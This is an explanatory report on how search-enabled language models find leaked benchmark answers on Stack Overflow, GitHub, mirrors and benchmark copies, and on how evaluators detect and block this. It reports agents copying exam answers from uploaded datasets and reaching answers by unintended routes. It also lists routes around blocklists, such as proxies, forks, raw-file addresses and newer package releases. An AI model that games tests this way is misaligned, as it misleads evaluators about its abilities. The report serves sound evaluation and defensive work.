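# Leaked answers from Stack Overflow and GitHub copies in language-model evaluations, and date filtering as a safeguard

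## What these evaluations measure and how answers leak into them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare language models. Many programming benchmarks take their tasks from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and GitHub, where open-source projects keep their code and discuss its bugs. The answers on both sites are public, and language models can now search the web while they work, so a model being tested may find the published answer to a task instead of working it out. One safeguard is to withhold everything dated after a chosen cutoff date from the model. This filter removes later pages that repeat the answer, provided it dates them correctly, but it also removes newer documentation that would have given the model legitimate help.

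*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines the parts of a test. A task is one problem with defined inputs and a standard of success, and a grader is the logic that scores the result. The harness is the software and settings used to run and score a model. It provides the task and tools, records each step and totals the results. The run log is the record of one attempt, including the system's searches, opened pages, commands and reasoning. Brand and Denain (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, reported in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score on a well-known bug-fixing test from 62.3% to 70.2%. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, whose settings include whether the model may search the web.

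A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that receives outside documents, or can fetch them, while it answers. In the simplest form, a program selects a few documents and places them in the prompt with the question. Newer systems fetch documents themselves. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a loop of reasoning, action and observation, in which the model identifies missing information, issues a query, reads the results and reasons again until it has an answer. A search returns a ranked list of addresses with short snippets of text. A visit opens one of those pages and extracts what is relevant to the task. According to OpenAI's documentation, its web search tool can also find a passage within an open page, and a model often consults more addresses than it cites. A leaked answer can therefore reach the model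 in a snippet, before it opens any page, without the source appearing in the citations.

Search raises scores considerably. Wang and colleagues quote figures showing that web access raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, from 25.4% to 38.6%. Some of that gain comes from ordinary research, and some may come from looking up the exam's answers.

### Why test makers draw on Stack Overflow and GitHub

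Scoring a model requires questions with known correct answers, and paying experts to write them is expensive. Stack Overflow and GitHub already contain questions and answers of this kind. On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one reply as accepted. On GitHub, a user reports a bug in an "issue" and a developer proposes a code change to fix it in a "pull request". Once the maintainers merge the pull request, the project has a record of a real bug, its fix and often tests that show the fix works.

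Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, built a thousand data-science problems from 451 Stack Overflow questions. They kept questions with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, then sampled 4,500 of them and scored those for clarity, usefulness and difficulty. Five authors rewrote the chosen questions so that a program could grade a model's answers. They added missing data and imports and wrote an average of 1.6 test cases per problem. For about a fifth of the problems, they also required or forbade particular commands, so that a slow loop would not pass where the asker had wanted a fast operation. The work took about 1,200 hours. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, in *DSCodeBench*, call DS-1000 a standard in its field but criticize its reference solutions for averaging only 3.6 lines. Short solutions are also the easiest to copy, since a single forum reply can contain the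 whole solution.

Lai and colleagues did foresee that models might have memorised answers. They tested Codex, an early OpenAI code model, on 20 problems from a popular exercise set whose solutions GitHub users had copied several thousand times. Codex got 72.5% of its attempts right. The figure fell to 50.8% when the researchers reworded the problems, and to 23.6% when they changed the required answer without making the problems harder (for example, the minimum instead of the maximum). In 36% of the changed cases, Codex still gave the answer to the old problem. The researchers therefore altered more than half of the problems in DS-1000 in these ways. These changes offer less protection when a model can use a search engine. Of the thousand problems, 451 stay close to the original question and another 152 differ only on the surface, so the solution posted on Stack Overflow should still be substantially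 right for about 600 of them. For the rest, a copied answer needs adapting, which is usually less work than finding the method.

*FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) relies on recent questions. It contains 672 questions with accepted answers, all asked between January 2023 and June 2024, on five fast-moving topics, including LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, and the game engine Godot 4. OpenAI's GPT-4o broke each question and answer into three or four short facts. The system being tested receives only the question and must find passages that support those facts in a collection of code and documentation from GitHub. In another version, it must also write an answer that contains the facts. The collection has no Stack Overflow threads, so the system can't retrieve the accepted answer from them in ordinary use, but it could find that answer if it were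 allowed to search the open web.

While building the set, Thakur and colleagues measured, for another purpose, how much the answer would help a search. A combination of four search methods returned 20 documents that together supported 70.0% of the facts when the queries were only the LangChain questions, and 88.1% when the queries were the facts themselves.

They also warn that their own benchmark will become contaminated, and they propose to keep adding new questions and to retire old topics. GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, the month of the last questions, and their results may already show the effect. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 mini produced 51.7% of the LangChain facts, while GPT-4o mini, whose training data end in October 2023, produced 39.5%. They suspect that the later training date explains the difference. The higher score could come from training on these threads or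 only on newer LangChain manuals, and the comparison does not show which.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to whole programs. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran those tests without and then with the rest of the change, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and writes its own change. It succeeds if the failing tests now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The project's own change, the reference fix, averages 33 lines and is available in a public pull request.

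Most published scores refer to SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI and hired software engineers screened for fairness. According to Brand and Denain, nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, and the engineers estimated that a colleague who knew the code could complete 91% of the tasks in less than an hour.

### Two routes for a leaked answer

Training-data contamination occurs when a model is trained on a test's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. OpenAI, which has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark's tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the reference fix, down to the line numbers.

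Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, showed models issues piece by piece, without the code, and had human experts judge what the models added from memory. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming and reordering the code, and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise did not affect success rates on tasks newer than the models, which is good evidence that the drop occurred because the disguised tasks were less familiar, not because they were harder.

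*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the data company Scale AI, introduced the term "search-time contamination" for cases in which retrieval supplies clues to an answer because the retrieved page derives from the evaluation set. This can happen even if the model has not memorized the answer. In one logged run, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research had worked out an answer to an exam question, then found a copy of the exam that a third party had uploaded to the dataset site Hugging Face, and replaced its own answer with the listed one.

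Their definition fits an exam whose questions experts wrote for the purpose. It fits benchmarks built from Stack Overflow and GitHub less well, because the original thread or pull request existed before the benchmark and so doesn't derive from it, but still gives away the answer. The term therefore has to cover any case in which a system retrieves an evaluation's answers during the test, whether from the original page, a copy of it or a copy of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues also distinguish three degrees of exposure: search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source passage, and pages that contain both question and answer. They argue that when the answer is on the page, the system can copy it instead of reasoning, and that the rate at which this happens differs widely between tests.

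A common defence against contamination is to use problems newer than the model. Jimenez and colleagues point out in SWE-bench that if an issue was created after a model's training date, its solution cannot have been in the training data. This does not stop a model from finding the solution through web search during the test. Search can turn up any answer made public by the day of the test, as long as the page is still online. That includes answers old enough to be in the training data and those published between the end of the training data and the test.

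Every item in DS-1000, FreshStack and SWE-bench satisfies *a* ≤ *t*, because the makers needed the answer to build the item. This is true however new the item is. A date filter replaces *t* with an earlier cutoff date *c*, so that a search finds the answer only if *a* ≤ *c*.

### One question, from posting to copy

A LangChain user posted Stack Overflow question 78256389 a few days after their program stopped working. The program split a text file into pieces and stored them in Chroma, a database for searching text by meaning. Chroma now rejected the component that turns text into numbers because its input names did not match the one Chroma required. The error message referred to a change Chroma made on November 7, 2023. The accepted answer replaced the component, SentenceTransformerEmbeddings, with HuggingFaceEmbeddings in a few lines of code.

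Stack Overflow releases its threads in a quarterly archive, under a Creative Commons licence that lets others republish them. Thakur and colleagues took this thread from the October 2024 archive because it concerned LangChain and had an accepted answer. They used GPT-4o to reduce it to five facts, including the cause of the error and the name of the replacement. In the GitHub collection, they found a sample script that loads Nike's financial filings into Chroma and supports three of the five facts. The script is the kind of result a fair search should return, because it uses the right component without mentioning the error, and the system still has to connect the two.

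The FreshStack paper prints this item in full as an illustration, including the accepted reply and all five facts, so the paper itself also leaks the answer. Other websites republish whole Stack Overflow threads. One such page, headed *ValueError*, copies a different thread from the benchmark's, in which another user asks about the same error. The question alone contains half the diagnosis, that LangChain's code had not kept up with an update to Chroma. Copies at addresses other than the original are called mirrors, and a blocklist that names only Stack Overflow does not block them.

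GPT-4o cannot have learned this thread in training, because its training data end in October 2023 and Chroma made the change in November. By the usual standard, the item is uncontaminated for that model. But if the model has a search tool and searches for the error message, it can find the thread, the paper and the mirrors.

### What the score is supposed to show

Looking up an existing answer can be legitimate. A programmer with a broken Chroma script should search for the error message, and if the accepted reply repairs the script, the job is done. Some tests measure that skill. BrowseComp, which Anthropic gives as an example of a test for research agents, contains questions whose answers are hard to find on the web and easy to check once found, so the task is to find the page that holds the answer.

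SWE-bench Verified is different because people read its score as a measure of how well a system repairs software. A developer with a new bug has no merged fix to look up, so a point earned by copying the reference fix is no evidence that the system can repair a new bug. Wang and colleagues make the same objection to leaked exam answers, arguing that copying fails on questions whose answers are not online.

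Han and colleagues recommend that developers of search agents favour tests of information seeking, because people mostly use such agents to find current information and to research topics. This is sensible advice for question answering. It is less useful for programming, where reading manuals and old forum threads is part of solving the problem, and a test without search would measure a way of working that few programmers use. Even in a pure search test, some pages are off limits, because a system that finds the benchmark's answer key has not done the kind of search the test is meant to measure.

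The same page can be fair evidence or a leak, depending on what the score is meant to show. If it is meant to show that a system gets programmers a working answer, a Stack Overflow thread containing that answer is fair, and only copies of the benchmark spoil the result. If it is meant to show that the system can solve problems nobody has yet solved, the thread, the reference fix and every mirror of them are leaks, but documentation that existed while the problem was unsolved is fair. Date filtering is for this second case, and is meant to put the system in the position of a programmer working after the bug was known but before the fix existed.

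## Mapping where copies of the answers are

To withhold an answer, an evaluator first has to know which URLs contain it. Stack Overflow threads, GitHub fixes and benchmark files spread in different ways.

### Copies of Stack Overflow threads

The Creative Commons licence on Stack Overflow threads lets anyone republish them, even for profit, as long as the copy credits the authors and keeps the same licence. Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, has published its archive of posts, the "data dump", since 2009, according to Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014). A copy site's operator can load the dump into a database and publish every thread without visiting the original.

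Stack Overflow's *Attribution Required* (2009) told republishers to name the source, link to the original question, name every author and link to each author's profile. An evaluator can find copies that follow these rules by searching for pages that link to a test question. Many copies don't follow them, and Stack Overflow's *Defending Attribution Required* (2010) reported that pages with no credit at all increasingly appeared in ordinary web searches. Some of these copying sites, known as scrapers, also invent author names and posting dates to make the original harder to find. To find copies that don't link to the question, the evaluator has to search for a distinctive line of the answer, preferably a line of code.

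Complaints will not remove every copy from the web. According to a reply in *Where do you report stackexchange siterip*, Stack Exchange asks users to report sites that relay its pages, omit the credit or claim ownership of the text. But a user pointed out in another thread, *Scrapers enter the scene*, that many scrapers meet all the conditions for reuse and so act legally.

In *Trouble In the House of Google*, published on Coding Horror in January 2011, Stack Overflow co-founder Jeff Atwood described how copies affected search results. Google had supplied 88.2% of the site's traffic in 2010, and during that year copies regularly began to rank above the original threads. Users complained that some searches returned a copy but not the original, and someone wrote a browser plug-in that sent readers from the copies to Stack Overflow. Google changed its ranking in January 2011 to favour original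 sites. According to Cutts's *Algorithm change launched*, the change affected slightly over 2% of queries, and fewer than half a percent of results changed enough for a user to notice. In 2015 a user of Stack Exchange's site for the typesetting program TeX still found a clone ranked above the original. A commenter in the same thread, *A website importing clone*, knew of at least ten more clone sites.

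These anecdotes are old, and Google's results have changed since. They still matter to an evaluator because a blocklist recreates the situation Atwood complained about by removing the original thread, which moves the copies up. An evaluator who checks a few searches by hand may never notice the copies when the original still ranks above them.

Programmers maintain lists of scraper sites, which can serve as a first blocklist. Ecosyste.ms' *uBlock-Origin-dev-filter* page describes one that covers copies of Stack Overflow, GitHub and the JavaScript package site NPM, in formats that a firewall can use. Its developer counts a site as a copycat if it automatically mirrors most of the content of Stack Overflow or GitHub, offers readers nothing extra and makes it hard to vote or reply. Such a site still counts if it clearly credits the source or machine-translates the content. Covering translated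 copies is useful to an evaluator because the code usually survives translation intact and a language model can read the rest. Ecosyste.ms also indexes separate lists for translated copies of Stack Overflow and GitHub.

But the developer made the list for people annoyed by their search results, so it omits some sites that an evaluator would want to block. Mirrors that people run to protect readers' privacy also show the accepted answers, but the list leaves them out unless they use aggressive tricks to climb the search rankings. It also leaves out sites that copy only a few hundred threads. New sites join the list only after someone reports them, and *uBlock-Origin-dev-filter*'s request page shows reports from April and May 2024 still waiting for action. In December 2025, Good First Issue listed the project's last change as April 24, 2025, so the list was missing any scraper that had opened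 since then.

The evaluator has to apply the blocklist to search results as well as page visits, because a firewall that stops the system from opening a copy still leaves that copy's snippet in the results.

Stack Exchange's data dumps also contain copies of the answers. In July 2024, Stack Exchange announced that it would stop posting the dumps on the Internet Archive. Users now have to log in and accept terms, quoted on Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* page, that rule out training a language model on the file. The last official release on the Internet Archive dates from April 2024, according to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, but volunteers have continued the series. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), a 91.6-gigabyte upload of posts up to the end of 2025, appeared on the Internet Archive in the first week of January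 2026. Stack Exchange Community shares the same files by torrent, and a later *Stack Exchange data dump* on Hugging Face runs to March 31, 2026.

Search engines are unlikely to index the contents of a compressed archive, so these files matter mainly when the system can download files and run commands. They can also cause trouble for an evaluator who builds a test from them or uses them in place of live search. The volunteers warn that Stack Exchange planted false entries in some dumps from June 2025 onward, though they had found none in the December release. Removing a thread from Stack Overflow would not solve the problem, since Archive Team lists a site that keeps deleted questions.

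Some answers are copied without the rest of the thread. Programmers paste lines from an accepted reply into a project on GitHub, often without mentioning the source, or explain the solution in a blog post. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites research by Yang and colleagues that found code moving from Stack Overflow to GitHub. No list of scrapers includes these copies, because they are in ordinary projects and blogs. The evaluator also has to decide which of them are leaks. In the Chroma example, the script that loads Nike's filings is fair evidence, but a blog post that describes the error and shows the replacement gives away the whole answer.

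### Copies of GitHub fixes

A bug fix spreads further than a forum reply because people copy software to use it. After a project merges the reference fix, each new copy of its current code contains the fix, even if the person copying it has never heard of the bug.

The nearest copies are on GitHub itself. A fork is a user's own copy of a repository and has its own address, so a blocklist that names only the project's pages misses it. Blocking GitHub's whole main domain stops access to the forks, but it also removes manuals and sample code that the system may fairly read. It also leaves parts of GitHub reachable. GitHub serves the plain text of files from a separate domain, and programs can request the same material through an API, which has its own address that a narrowly written block can miss.

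Studies have found a great deal of duplicate code. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) examined 428 million files from 4.5 million GitHub projects and found only 85 million distinct ones. The study excluded forks, so the duplicates came from projects that people had set up separately. *The Stack Dedup*, a dataset for training code models, draws on a larger collection from 2021 and 2022, in which about one in ten files were unique (5.28 billion of 51.76 billion). *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication* cites a study of 8,000 projects that found copying between projects was common at every scale, from a few lines to a whole project. One reason is that developers often store a library's code inside the program that uses it.

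Given these studies, an evaluator should not assume that a file from a popular project exists in only one place. However, the figures do not measure how many copies of a particular fix exist. An average of ten copies per file could come from a small number of files that millions of projects share, and a copy someone made before the fix still contains the bug.

Some copies hold a large part of GitHub. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, released in 2026, contains more than 110 terabytes of code from 224 million repositories, as they stood in August 2025. A program can query the Python files without downloading the rest, and blocking GitHub does not prevent this because Hugging Face stores the data. The collection has no pull requests or change histories, so a system would have to find a fix by comparing the repaired file with the broken one it received, which is easy if it can run commands.

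The same collection can help an evaluator find copies. It stores each distinct file once, under a fingerprint computed from the text, and lists the repositories that contain it. The evaluator can compute the fingerprint of the file as it was just after the fix and look up where else it appears. This finds only exact copies, so later versions of the file need their own searches. The collection also groups files that are at least roughly 70% alike. However, a fix of a few dozen lines barely changes a long file, so the broken and repaired versions will often fall into the same group. The evaluator then has to check each candidate for the changed lines.

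A proxy fetches a page from the original site when a visitor requests it and shows it under the proxy's own address, so it does not need to store a copy. For example, the GitHub page for BigCode's *The Stack v2 & StarCoder2Data* also loads from a private address whose name has no connection with GitHub or with BigCode, the project that made the dataset. Because a proxy can relay any public page, including a pull request merged that morning, a search for existing copies of a fix may miss the proxy. Evaluators can block the proxies they know of, but anyone can set up another.

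Developers also mirror their projects on other code hosts, and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, collects repositories from GitHub. Git, the program that tracks changes in these projects, can copy a project's history along with its files. A full mirror therefore contains the reference fix as a separate change with its explanation, which is easier for a system to copy than the repaired file alone. The repository inside the test harness can leak the fix in the same way if its history continues past the buggy version.

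The most ordinary place to find a copy of a fix is the software's next release. Django's developers, for example, publish each version as a package that any Python user can install. If a harness gives the system an old version of Django and lets it install packages, the system can download a newer version and read the corrected file. The evaluator could block the package index, but the system may need it to install tools for the task. A better rule would allow the index but refuse releases from after the cutoff date. Such a rule is easier to apply here than in most places because package indexes record when each release appeared.

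### Copies of the benchmarks

A copy of a benchmark can compromise an evaluation more than a copy of a thread, because it pairs each question with the answer the grader expects. Hugging Face lets the makers of a dataset require users to request access. Han and colleagues point out that anyone with access can upload the data again without this restriction, on purpose or by accident. The agents they tested retrieved Hugging Face copies for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

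Blocking Hugging Face lowered the agents' overall scores on that exam much less than turning off search did. Han and colleagues infer that much of the useful evidence is on other sites, including papers, blogs and mirrors, which may also contain leaked answers. Some of this evidence is surely legitimate research material, and the comparison does not separate it from leaks. Blocking Hugging Face's domain also doesn't block all of its pages, since at least one dataset page, for *The Stack*, is available under another company's domain.

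Some dataset makers put a canary in their files, a unique string that accompanies a request to keep the data out of training sets. An evaluator can search for this string to find copies. But if someone converts the dataset to another format and keeps only the questions and answers, the search will miss that copy, so the evaluator should also search for the wording of several questions.

Research on a benchmark creates more copies. Papers print sample items, as the FreshStack paper did with the Chroma question. Researchers also publish run logs so that others can check their results, and these logs can contain the question, the retrieved page and the answer. Han and colleagues removed the answer from the example in their paper to prevent further leakage, and also released the complete logs of their experiments. Even an unpublished run can leave parts of a question and the agent's guesses where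 later agents may find them, because some commercial websites turn each search query into a permanent public page.

Anthropic's results on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, show how hard it is to complete a blocklist in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 first reported a score of 86.81% for a version with several agents working together. In March 2026 the company reported that an improved detection program had flagged 11 answers that the agents had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic extended its blocklist, removed the leaks and reran the 11 questions. The agents still got eight of them right, and the score fell to 86.57%. For a single agent, the program flagged three answers that the earlier version had missed. Anthropic marked those wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

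Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking all 11 answers wrong, because the agents could reach most of those answers without the leaks. Marking them all wrong would have lowered the score for the team of agents by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. A rerun does give the agents a second attempt, so it may be slightly generous. Both effects are small, and it matters more to someone compiling a blocklist that Anthropic already had one, along with a program to detect cheating, and still had to extend both after publishing its results.

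The system card also includes the blocklist Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam. Other evaluators can start from this list but should expect to add to it. Eleven days after the first corrections to the document, in early February, Anthropic reported three more cases of cheating on that exam and lowered the model's score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

### What a blocklist catches and what dates the copies carry

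The date attached to a copy may record when someone wrote the answer, when someone copied it or when a server last changed the file. The table shows which of these it most likely records for each type of copy.

| Type of copy | Does a blocklist catch it? | Date it is likely to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Scraper or translated copy of a thread | Only if the list names the site | The original posting date, the copying date, a false date or none |
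| Data dump that volunteers uploaded again | Only if it covers the file host or torrent | The upload date on the file; original dates on the posts inside |
| Answer pasted into a blog | Rarely | The date of the blog post, sometimes a later revision |
| Answer pasted into a repository | Only with a block on the whole code host | The date of the change, or none on a plain file |
| Fork on GitHub | Yes, with a block on the whole domain; no, with a block on the project alone | The fork's creation date or the dates of the original changes |
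| GitHub raw-file or API address | Only if the list covers that address | Often none on a raw file; recorded dates in API results |
| Proxy of GitHub or Hugging Face | Only if the list names the proxy | The date on the original page, the date of the visit or none |
| Mirror on another code host | Only if the list names the host | The dates of the original changes, which may precede their publication |
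| Large code dataset | Only if the list covers the dataset host | The dataset's release date; less reliable dates on single files |
| Newer package release | Only with a block on the package index, which also stops legitimate installs | The release date, after the fix |
| Benchmark that a user uploaded again | Only if the list covers the host or the specific copy | The upload date, after the benchmark's release |
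| Paper or run log with test items | Rarely | The publication date, sometimes a later revision |

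## Checking question-answering runs for leaked answers

A blocklist always misses some copies, so an evaluator also has to check after the test whether the system saw any answers. To do this, the evaluator needs logs with the text of every snippet and page as the system received it, because pages may later change or vanish. Commercial research agents often return only a report and the addresses they visited, so for those agents Wang and colleagues had to match the questions against the visited pages and confirm each leak by hand.

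### Matching addresses

The easiest check is to look only at the addresses an agent retrieved. Han and colleagues flagged a question if any address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the benchmark, such as "hle" for Humanity's Last Exam. In May and June 2025 they ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on that exam, on SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The agents answered each GPQA question four times. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent retrieved a matching address.

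| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The check misses leaked answers on sites other than Hugging Face, as well as Hugging Face copies with unexpected names. Han and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. Those agents may still have found answers on other sites, so a rate near zero on this check does not show that they avoided leaked answers.

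It can also flag unrelated pages. The letters "hle" occur in "athlete", so a Hugging Face dataset about athletes would count as a copy of the exam. The printed code is also case-sensitive, so it would miss a copy named "HLE" unless an earlier step had converted the addresses to lowercase. Each agent had fewer than 90 matches on the exam, so a person could read through them.

Wang and colleagues used a much longer list of patterns for six medical benchmarks, including GitHub, Hugging Face, study sites such as Quizlet and Course Hero, and any address that contains a word like "quiz", "question" or "test". The longer list finds more copies but also flags many harmless pages. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved a flagged address for 994 of the 2,450 questions in one benchmark, MedXpertQA, but found a page with the answer for only 23 of them. On programming questions, a list that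 includes GitHub would flag almost every run, because GitHub also hosts legitimate manuals and sample code.

### Matching the question's text

The next check looks for the question itself in the retrieved text. Wang and colleagues measure the longest unbroken passage that the question and the page share, and divide its length by the length of the question:

overlap = length of longest shared passage ÷ length of question

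If a page repeats 300 consecutive characters of a 400-character question, the overlap is 0.75. The check works at any address, including an unlisted blog or proxy. It takes almost no compute once the harness has saved the text.

The overlap measure can miss copies because the matching passage has to be unbroken. If a copy differs by one word in the middle of the question, the overlap drops to about 0.5, although a reader would call the two texts the same. A translated or reworded copy scores near zero. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), which searched bug reports for the names of the files that needed fixing, reports its counts as lower bounds because its search could find only exact matches.

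Programming questions also cause false alarms because many consist largely of an error message that unrelated pages quote in full. In the Chroma example, a page about the same error could share a long passage with the test question without offering a solution. An evaluator can reduce these false alarms by matching the asker's own sentences and code separately from the error output.

An exact copy of a question may not include the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which looks for test items in text that models generate, therefore counts three levels separately: the whole question, the question with its options or accompanying passage, and all of these with the reference answer. It does not count an answer that belongs to a different question in the same text. This rule is also useful for web pages that list hundreds of exam questions, where the right answer to one question may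 appear under another. The rule is harder to apply to code, since two correct solutions can share hardly any text.

### Using a leak judge

A language model used to judge leaks can recognise an answer in a different form. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro, giving it the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. Under their prompt, the text counts as a leak only if it contains long verbatim stretches of the question and explicitly pairs them with the correct answer. A similar case with a patient of a different age does not count, nor does a textbook passage from which the system could deduce the answer.

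They compared the judge's decisions with those of human readers. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, about 95% of the leaks the judge reported were real (its precision). The readers checked only reported leaks there, so they could not tell how many the judge had missed. On the first 160 questions of another benchmark, Medbullets, the readers looked for leaks themselves. All the leaks the judge reported were real, and it found 83.3% of those that existed (its recall). But the judge reported only ten leaks in all of Medbullets, counting each search step separately, so the recall figure is based on at most a dozen real leaks.

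With this judge, Wang and colleagues found leaked answers in all six benchmarks. The counts below are for Tongyi Deep Research.

| Benchmark | Questions tested | With a flagged address | With question and answer on a page | Share with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 162 | 42 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 95 | 9 | 3.0% |
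| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 72 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 | 23 | 0.9% |

The agent found the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a 2022 dataset drawn from Indian medical entrance exams. Its age helps explain the high rate, since websites have had longer to copy the questions, but MedQA is older and has a much lower rate. All the leaked answers in the table belong to questions that also had a flagged address. The table probably misses leaks on sites outside the list, so its shares are more likely to be too low than too high.

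A judge for programming questions would need a different prompt. A better test is whether the page presents the same problem, or another with the same cause, together with its solution. If the judge required verbatim text, it would pass the original Stack Overflow threads behind the reworded problems in DS-1000 as clean. Flagging any page that helps would be just as wrong, because it would rule out fair evidence such as the Nike script in the Chroma example.

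The judge also needs access to enough of the run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the logs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so a judge given only the customer's request and the reply had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault, but this flagging can only have been indiscriminate. When the same model checked every step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. An evaluator can test a leak judge in the same way by inserting a leaked page into clean logs and subtracting the judge's flag rate on the originals from its flag rate on the altered copies.

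*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) used an agent as a judge to check for leaked answers, in case its blocklists were incomplete. The judge could search the prompt, data, reasoning and tool calls of all 60 runs. It had to write up its evidence and return a verdict of "contaminated", "clean" or "needs human review". The third verdict is useful for programming questions, where people will often disagree about whether a page gives away the answer.

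People usually check only the runs that a judge model flags. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every log from Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the flagged ones by hand and marked the confirmed leaks as wrong answers. In July 2026, Anthropic again combined a blocklist with a model's review of every log when it tested Claude Opus 5. Having people review only the flagged runs removes false alarms but doesn't find leaks that the judge missed.

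A model judge can miss many cases. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, GPT-5 inspected 46 runs for cheating. Every run it flagged was a real case, but it passed many other cases as harmless. The paper calls GPT-5 reliable as an inspector, but this is true only of the runs it flagged. To estimate how many cases a judge misses, evaluators have to read a large random sample of the runs it passed. If they read 100 such runs and find no leaks, the true leak rate among passed runs could still be as high as 3.6%, which is more than the rate Han and colleagues found on Humanity's Last Exam.

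Judging every page is also expensive. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on the judge model, compared with $384 to run their main agent. Sending the judge only pages with a suspicious address or high text overlap would save money, but it would miss any leaks that those cheaper checks miss.

### Rerunning questions with the source blocked

A system may retrieve a leaked answer that it would have reached anyway. An evaluator can check whether the leak raised accuracy by blocking the source and rerunning the affected questions. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the questions they had flagged fell by about 15 percentage points.

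They needed this experiment because their first comparison of flagged and unflagged questions gave inconsistent results. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was over 10 points higher on the flagged questions for Sonar Pro and 20 points higher for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every flagged question correctly, about 7 points better than on the rest, but each had only about 50 flagged questions and the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the flagged questions than on the others, and sometimes did slightly worse.

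The blocked rerun gave a different result for GPQA. With Hugging Face blocked, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the questions for which it had found a copy, so the copies had helped. The results probably differ because the flagged questions were harder. Suppose an agent searches longest when it is stuck and so finds leaked answers mostly for hard questions. The leaks raise its score on those questions from 60% to 75%. If it also gets 75% of the easier, clean questions right, the two groups have the same score, and comparing them doesn't show the 15-point gain.

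Wang and colleagues assume that the groups of questions they compare are equally difficult, but their results make that doubtful. On MedMCQA, the agent answered 90.2% of questions correctly when its searches returned no flagged address, but only 61.7% when it found the question without the answer. Finding another copy of a question should not make it so much harder to answer. Hard questions probably led to longer searches, which turned up more copies.

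With Stack Overflow questions, the bias could be in the opposite direction. Popular threads are copied more often, and models are more likely to have learned their solutions in training. A system would do well on these questions even without search, so comparing them with obscure ones would exaggerate the effect of the leaks. Dropping the leaked questions doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining ones may be of a different kind. When *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* removed bug reports that named a file to be fixed, along with the reports paired with them, the remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those it excluded.

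Wang and colleagues also compared the agent's answers to the same questions before and after it saw a leak. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time when the leaked answer appeared and 79% one step later. On MedQA, the figure rose from 8% to 90%. Part of the rise is an artefact, because they counted a step with no answer as wrong and some agents had not answered yet. But steps that returned only a flagged address showed no such rise, so the artefact is unlikely to explain all of it.

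A blocked rerun can understate the effect of the leak if the system finds the same answer on another site. It can also overstate the effect, because blocking a whole site may remove legitimate material. Results also vary between runs, so the evaluator should repeat the flagged questions without the block for comparison. Even then, a rerun cannot show whether a correct answer came from reasoning or memory. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers found that leading agents often use the web to confirm answers they already have. In those cases, the leak doesn't raise the score, but the correct answer is still poor evidence of research skill.

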